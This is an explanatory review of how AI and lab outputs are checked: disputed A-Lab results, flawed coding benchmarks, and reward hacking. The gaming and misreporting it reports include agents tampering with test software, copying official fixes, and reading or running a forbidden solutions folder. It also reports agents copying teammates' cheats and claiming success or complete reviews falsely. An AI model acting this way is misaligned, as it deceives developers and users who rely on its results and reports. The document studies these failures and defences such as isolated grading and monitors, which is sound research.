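Other results suggest a small benefit. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On one core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

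Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on biology tests, but there was a large gap between those scores and what people achieved. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did not do significantly better on the task where the team could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because it is easier to learn handling skills by watching someone. The models and people's experience with them have changed since 2025, so the gap may have changed too.

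### When the measurement is in dispute

In all these projects, people broadly agreed on how to tell whether an experiment had worked. There was no such agreement about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

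A-Lab's robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then sent X-rays through the product. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models compared the pattern with the one calculated for the target, and a second program checked the fit. A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They accepted that the robots had made something each time, but argued that the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known to chemists.

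Much of the disagreement is about disorder, which in many crystals means that two kinds of atom share the same set of positions at random. In an ordered version, each kind has its own positions. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contains only ordered versions, because the usual calculations can't represent a position that is partly one atom and partly another. A target could therefore look new even though chemists had long known its disordered version, and the two versions may have almost the same X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues judged that this probably applied to two thirds of the claimed successes.

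They also objected that the software looked for evidence that the target was present without checking whether known materials could explain the pattern. If someone heats X, Y and Z together to make XYZ, the product may be a mixture of XY and YZ, or just the unreacted ingredients. A good fit to XYZ is therefore weak evidence unless those alternatives fit worse.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could do a better analysis but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, found the approach interesting but said a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the robots had made.

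The A-Lab team later checked the patterns by hand. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* reports the results and explains that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

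The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, counting partly disordered versions as successes. For each of the 36, the team found that the pattern fits satisfactorily only if the mixture includes the target. This finding contradicts some of the critics' identifications, but it doesn't answer their main objection, because a compound can be present in the powder without being new to science.

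## How can a procedure pass its check and still be wrong?

A-Lab's critics argued that its check could accept the wrong material. A wrong program can also pass software tests, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A correct program can be unusable for reasons the tests don't measure, such as missing documentation. And a model can pass without doing the task, for instance by copying the official fix.

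### Tests that accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how often tests accept wrong code. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference solution, using a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs.

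| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. A patch that behaves differently from the reference solution isn't always wrong, because an issue rarely specifies what should happen on every input. The last column is therefore the safer estimate. Some accepted patches were plainly useless, such as one that set up encrypted connections only for the file names that appeared in the tests.

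Comparing the patches with the reference solution also kept Rajan from counting correct patches as successful attacks. When Sonnet 5.5 had no access to the reference solution, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the official fix. The model may have memorized the fix in training, but the shortest patch that passes is often the right one for a small bug.

Wrong patches get through less often when a model is trying to solve the task. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for open-source projects, and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement when run and several model reviews agreed. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of passing runs. It used different runs and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a new test that the reference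 solution passed. Such a test may be too strict, so the true rate remains very uncertain.

Weak tests have also let wrong patches into training data. SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks, includes 5,016 agent runs that its makers kept because the patches passed the tests, then used to train a coding model. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference solution, and 169 gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the issue. A reviewing model judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes and most of the others harmless. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more, so both models judged 6.4% of the 873 patches wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person checked the models' labels.

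One of the wrong fixes removed two security checks from a login service. But in 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. In NVIDIA's newer Open-SWE-Traces, the same kind of audit found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded patches (2.3%).

It isn't clear how much harm these errors do. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on new problems. The effect could be larger for repairs to large projects, where wrong patches have more ways to pass.

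### Tests that reject correct patches

Checks also often fail correct procedures. OpenAI warned in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and it had engineers review 1,699 tasks to select 500 better ones, but many faults remained. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that at least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of these tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are sound.

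In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that was missing from the description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A correct solution that organises its code differently fails before the first test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what was described. One description covers a single fix to a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three issues.

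A model can pass a task's tests by remembering the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing such a task is better evidence that the model remembers the project than that it can program well.

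OpenAI therefore recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% to be broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

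Yet the best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task must also pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too weak, but models probably also passed some by remembering or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

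### Testing the tests

Models can quickly write more tests to catch wrong procedures, but the new tests need checking too. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to catch the wrong patches that its attacks had produced. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed on it, so adding them unchecked would have made the tasks impossible. The reasons for failure included wrong import paths and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

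Asking a model to judge the tests was a poor substitute for running them. In one experiment, a model read the new tests and decided whether they would block the wrong patches. It judged that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but only one was. Rajan later required every new test to be run, and to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, a model wrote a test that met both conditions.

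These two conditions don't catch tests that are too strict. The `get_annotation` tests would meet both, because they accept the official solution and reject the original code. Finding the fault requires a second correct solution, written differently. The AI company Reflection uses this method for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). One agent looks for requirements that the description leaves open and, where practical, writes an alternative solution to see if the tests reject it. Another writes incomplete solutions to see if the tests accept them. For command-line tasks, the reference solution must also earn full marks five times in a row, and a script that does nothing must earn zero five times, which exposes tests with inconsistent results.

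Scientific tasks often need a tolerance because two correct calculations can differ slightly. If the tolerance is too generous, the grader accepts wrong answers. Rajan tested this without a model, by corrupting the correct outputs for 40 tasks in 780 ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five accepted a map in which every value was 34% too high, and another accepted a table whose key results were missing. Earlier attacks by a model had not exposed any of these five faults.

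### Work that passes but isn't ready to use

Even good tests usually check only what a program does. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

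Their decisions were noisy. They accepted only about 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. An AI system's merge rate is therefore more meaningful when divided by that figure, so a rate of 34% becomes 34/68 = 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some of these had poor code quality, some broke something else in the project, and some didn't fix the issue.

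The agents may still have been able to write acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may be different now. Test scores seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

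The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, because most of the failed patches the maintainers saw had real faults.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, gives more detail about what was missing. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, and none was ready to merge. These are the problems in the four that had passed:

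| Problem | Patches (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so even an unfinished patch could save time. The estimate is rough, covers only four patches and doesn't come from the projects' own maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than much everyday software.

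A program can check some of these requirements, such as formatting, but someone or something has to read the documentation. For web pages, which must also look right, the Qwen team combines execution with a judge. The team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that judges working from source code and screenshots led its model to write longer and longer code, which raised the score. In the team's replacement, a model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and the judge grades the recording together with the code. With this judge as the reward, the code stayed about the same length. When the team used it to choose the best of four answers for further training, the model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84.

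### Passing without doing the task

The Qwen team also studied how its model passed repair tasks. Automated reviewers checked the full record of each attempt, including every command the model ran and every file it opened. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
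|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team takes the low pass rates of attempts that involve tampering as a sign that its precautions had made tampering less rewarding. But the model may tamper mainly when it is stuck, in which case those attempts would have a low pass rate even if tampering sometimes works.

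Records like these depend on a reviewer recognising a shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided this problem by planting the shortcut themselves. They added a folder called `admin`, containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks, and installed software that recorded every access. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't tell the agent to stay out. Five models then did the tasks with different instructions. The table shows how often they used the folder:

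| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings shorten the instructions. The rates without a warning are hard to interpret, because an agent might reasonably assume that it may read any file in its workspace. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The general warning is closest to what a developer can usually provide, since developers can't name loopholes they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. A specific ban worked much better,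 though GLM-5.2 got around one by reasoning that it could run the files as long as it didn't read them.

With the general warning, the agents used the folder more often on harder tasks, which fits the idea that models look for shortcuts when they are stuck. All these rates are minimums, because the software could detect only the planted shortcut.

A model that rarely takes one shortcut may often take another. Roth and colleagues gave the four models other than Gemini two more tests of cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

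### From one exploit to other misbehaviour

Training that rewards exploits can also affect behaviour outside programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes Anthropic experiments in which Claude models learned to exploit coding tasks during training. In unrelated settings, the models then pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. *Countdown-Code* reproduces part of this in a small, open test environment, where learned reward hacking carried over to new kinds of task, but it does not claim to study strategic deception. It also notes that the Anthropic experiments left open whether reinforcement learning creates the tendency or only strengthens an existing one.

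Attempts to prevent this by shaping the model's values have had limited success. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter open model "character training", which teaches a model to follow a set of values or rules, and then rewarded it in exploitable coding environments. The character training didn't prevent reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving elsewhere if it learned to exploit tests, but they did not.

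Exploits can also spread without training when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, most of them with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions banned writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

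When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was similar for agents in a team with an empty record of earlier work (4 of 68). But when agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat copied it 94% of the time, while those that saw only honest work in the record cheated 4% of the time.

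Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an acceptance looks like permission and because the record shows them a method that works. The second reason may still apply after a rejection. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would help.

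Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early, before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

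Models differed greatly in how often they copied an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, because Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The experiments show how quickly an exploit can spread once a check accepts it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

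### Separate grading and unseen tests

The most direct protection is to keep the agent away from anything that affects its grade. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes doing this for 69 long programming tasks. The grader copies the agent's files into a separate container, rebuilds the program from source and runs it without letting it read the expected results or write the score. If the program doesn't build, or fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero.

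The developers found many of the weak points by attacking their own graders. In one task, a submission read the expected results from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. In another, where the goal was to make encryption code faster, a submission stored earlier answers and returned them when the same inputs came up again. It appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

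Changing the inputs also helps when a model has memorised the expected outputs, which can happen because many programming languages and protocols have public test suites. Zeng and colleagues alter some of the tests, for example by using different account balances in tests of a blockchain program. Hidden tests also catch unintentional mistakes. One agent built a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. The public tests had only two cases for that kind of layout, while the hidden tests had 22.

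Rajan reports two measurements of how well such defences work. In one project, an AI attacker and an AI repairer took turns improving graders that ran in isolation. This lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, although the figures don't separate the effects of isolation and repair. Rajan also had Sonnet 5.5 try to attack the grading software of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version. The only attack that worked was on a mathematical proof, where the submission got Lean to skip its kernel's check. Running a second, independent checker, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, guards against this kind of failure.

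Isolation does not catch an agent that copies the official fix from the internet. The fix is correct, so it passes every hidden test, even in a separate container. To detect the copying, someone has to look at how the agent got the fix.

### Monitoring how the model got its answer

The Qwen team added a monitor to its training to catch shortcuts. The monitor checks the agent's commands, network use and edits for patterns such as a search for the original pull request. When it finds one, the attempt gets a lower reward. An AI reviewer regularly reads a sample of recent attempts, and the team adds any new shortcuts to the list of patterns.

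These are the average results on three sets of repair tasks, for one model trained without the monitor and one trained with it:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no sign of a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. The monitor removed dishonest passes and also raised the share of honest ones by half. Without the monitor, honest performance fell sharply late in training, though many attempts still passed.

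The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to count its honest passes. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, passes that used it would be counted as honest. Vaid describes a similar problem in earlier research by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor judged harmless. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The Qwen monitor checks actions instead of reasoning, and it is harder to copy a fix without leaving a trace in the commands. Even so, a monitor that wasn't used in training would give a more trustworthy count.

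Reflection uses a judge in a similar role for Beam. The judge examines submissions that pass the tests, and any it classifies as exploits get no credit. Relying on a judge makes the execution check less independent of descriptions, but the judge's task is easier than it would be without the tests, because it has to recognise signs of cheating in a record of what happened rather than predict whether the code will work.

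### Do checks have to keep changing?

The Qwen team goes further and argues that no fixed check can guide a model indefinitely. It assesses checks by three criteria:

- **Scalability**: whether the check is cheap enough for the huge number of attempts in training.
- **Faithfulness**: how much of what the user wants the check measures.
- **Robustness**: whether its verdicts stay reliable on unusual or adversarial answers, and as the model learns to exploit them.

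In the team's view, a check should be scalable, faithful and robust, but most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but measure only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and can consider much more, but a strong model learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but can't grade millions of attempts. Users know best what they wanted, but they seldom say so clearly. In the team's records of programmers working with an AI assistant, 76.6% of the replies after the initial request were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive.

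The team argues that people can't state everything they want in advance, so every check leaves gaps, and a stronger model finds more of them. It concludes that the check must improve along with the model, and cites Rice's theorem as support. The theorem states that no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But that is equally true for weak and strong models, and people can still prove a particular program correct, so the theorem adds little to the case for changing checks over time.

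Rajan's attacks are better evidence. With the same tests and prompt, the share of tasks with an accepted patch that behaved differently rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a newer model. Repairing a benchmark once didn't solve the problem. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 could still exploit 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. Reflection also reports having to remove tasks when new exploits appeared during training.

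The monitoring experiment can't show how much of the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% came from updating the monitor, because it compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all. A fair test of the updates would include a third model, trained with a monitor that never changed.

Some fixed checks have also held up well so far. Using one-shot attacks, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in only 2 of 62 Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks. On a related set of 61 scientific tasks, an agent with an hour per attempt exploited none. Lean's kernel doesn't need new rules each time a model gets better at mathematics, although people still have to check that it runs and that the theorem is the intended one. These tasks define a correct result more completely, which leaves fewer gaps to exploit. The Qwen team's claim is therefore most convincing for everyday software, where the tests cover only part of what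 the user wants.

Better models can also make checks easier to repair. Rajan's attacks and comparisons on SWE-bench Verified cost only $14.36 in model calls, and OpenAI notes that its audits would have been much harder with earlier models. A developer could rerun such an audit whenever a stronger model becomes available and replace only the tests that the audit breaks.

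## Does execution catch answers that are confident and wrong?

Trusting a model's report that its procedure works would take less effort than building and repairing checks, and it would be reasonable if the model were calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its success rate. For example, about 80% of the patches to which a calibrated model assigns an 80% chance of working do work. For a task with many steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole task eventually succeeds, because several different next steps may all be reasonable.

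*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of three models from late 2025. Each model wrote patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second copy could explore the patched project but couldn't run the tests.

| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate | Discrimination |
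|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination matters more here than overconfidence, because a developer could correct the overconfidence by lowering every estimate. A copy of GPT-5.2 Codex that always answered "35%" would be perfectly calibrated on these tasks but would not help a developer decide which patches to accept.

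One likely reason is that whatever misled the model when it wrote the patch also misleads it as a reviewer. Simple favouritism doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and the estimates were too high in every pairing.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating made the estimates more realistic. In one case, a patch was supposed to add an identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for working and failing patches by about the same amount, so it didn't help the model tell them apart.

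### How often do agents report success after failing?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with what they had done in simulated customer-service tasks. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that it had changed a booking and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent reported success anyway. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

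False reports made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Independent checking may discourage false reports, but telecom was the only domain that had it, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

These percentages are shares of failures, but a customer who reads "your refund is on its way" needs to know how often such messages are false. Even if the agents also reported success in all 8,146 successful runs, 616 of their 8,762 success reports (7%) would be false. The share would be higher on tasks that agents fail more often.

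Agents also misreport how much work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, but agents left at least one unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report either falsely claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% but left the gap unmentioned in 66%, so counting only false claims would make it look much more honest than it was.

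Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave programmers in ordinary use. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes and passed 225 tests, then falsely reported "Done" when it had sent the result to the wrong repository.

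### Checking a report

To check a report, someone first has to split it into separate claims, since one sentence may be true and the next false. Each claim then needs suitable evidence. A log shows what the agent did, the files show what it left behind, and a fresh run shows whether the result works. These cases come from Yang and colleagues' study:

| Claim in the report | Evidence | What it showed |
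|---|---|---|
| The to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 | Files | There were ten |
| The new version was running and healthy | Log | The health check was for an older version |
| A search would now show all serious findings | Files | The agent had raised the default limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| A plugin should now start normally | Fresh run | It still hung, because the agent had tested it with a stand-in for the real service |

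The evidence must cover the same version and conditions as the claim. The health check in the second row and the plugin test in the fourth were both genuine, but neither supported what the agent reported.

Logs and fresh runs also provide different evidence. Running the reviewed program again cannot show whether the agent had read its files. Smyth and colleagues checked this in the output of the agent's tools, counting a file as opened if the output included any line found in no other file. Even with a complete log of the plugin's repair, someone would still have to run the plugin to find out whether it starts. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because an agent's own notes are just another report.

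Models can do part of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each claim with the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they only asked the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The labels used to score the model also came from reading the records, so this test can't count errors that only a new run would expose.

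Older judges did much worse in Advani's study. When they read the full record of each run, the best judge scored only 0.58 at telling real success from false success. Removing the agent's closing message raised that score to 0.64, the highest in the study. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete.

### What is a pass worth?

Executing a procedure gives evidence that doesn't depend on its author's confidence, but a pass is weaker evidence the more often faulty procedures also pass. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals work, and a check passes 95% of those (38) and 10% of the other 60 (6). Then 44 proposals pass and 38 of them work, so a proposal that passes has about an 86% chance of working.

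Now suppose the model learns to write failing proposals that pass 40% of the time. The check lets through 24 of them, and the probability falls to 38/62, or 0.61. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(works | pass) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of proposals that work, s is the share of working proposals that pass, and f is the share of failing proposals that pass. Passing the same check is weaker evidence on harder tasks, where fewer proposals work. If only 10% of proposals work and the check has its original error rates, a proposal that passes has a 0.51 probability of working.

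Evaluators can estimate s by running the check on solutions they know are right, preferably several written in different ways. They can estimate f with solutions they know are wrong, but these have to resemble the wrong solutions the model writes. That makes f less stable than s. For example, more attacks on the same tests succeeded with a newer model.

The share of working proposals, p, is usually unknown, because finding out which ones work is the purpose of the check. An evaluator can work backwards from the pass rate:

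p = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

With a pass rate of 44%, this gives (0.44 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.40, which is correct. But the estimate will be far too high if f has risen unnoticed. If proposals that don't work pass 40% of the time, the overall pass rate is 62%. A developer who still believes that f is 10% will calculate that 61% of proposals work and that a proposal that passes works with probability 0.94. In fact, only 40% work, and the probability is 0.61. The developer will think the model has improved when it has only become better at passing the check.

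A more direct method is to examine a random sample of passed proposals much more thoroughly. This estimates the probability without needing p, s or f. A sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the true value, provided the second examination is reliable.

A second automatic check can also help. If it has the original error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, passing both raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.98. If it always gives the same verdict as the first check, the probability stays at 0.86.

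### When a model writes its own tests

Mistakes in a model's code and in its tests are often related. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for ordinary lists and then test it on an ordinary list. The test passes, but the bug remains. Writing more tests may not help, because the agent can overlook the same case each time.

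Tao and colleagues therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents. The test agent sees the bug report and the original software but not the patch, and its test has to fail on the original software. The repair agent can then revise its patch up to five times but can't change the test. In one repair to Django, a framework for building websites, the first patch checked an argument only `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check for empty lists. The test exposed this, and the agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`.

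Separate agents can still misread the bug report in the same way. To measure the tests' quality, the researchers counted how many failed on the original software and passed with the reference solution. Only 22.2% of tasks got such a test from a small Qwen model, compared with 87.8% from GPT-5.6 Sol. They then gave tests from different sources to the same Qwen repair agent:

| Source of the tests | Tasks solved |
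|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| The benchmark itself | 69.4% |

Execution feedback made self-correction worse when the tests were poor. If a test is wrong, correct code can fail it, and the agent may then break the code while trying to fix it. Farrag cites a 2026 study in which agents damaged correct work after someone told them it was wrong, and earlier research in which models spoiled correct answers while trying to improve them without outside feedback.

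Better tests reversed the effect. After training, the Qwen test agent produced a valid test for 62.2% of tasks. With those tests, a repair agent that was also trained solved 72.6% of tasks, compared with 68.3% without tests. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

Even a strong model's tests can miss most of what matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol repaired software using tests written by another copy of itself, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Pro tasks usually require several changes in behaviour, but each model-written test concentrated on one.

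Agents working alone often write code that prints results without checking them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models from 2025 on 500 repair tasks. In the five models that regularly wrote test files, print statements outnumbered assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved. A printed value can help investigate a bug, but the model still has to judge whether the value is right.

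Asking agents for more or fewer new test files made little difference to how many tasks they solved. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with the ordinary instructions and 359 when told to write tests. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as much input text and solved 13 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show that the presence of a new test file is poor evidence that a repair works. They don't show that testing is useless, because the agents could still run the projects' existing tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures agents' tests more directly, by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the tests fail.

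### Errors with nothing to run

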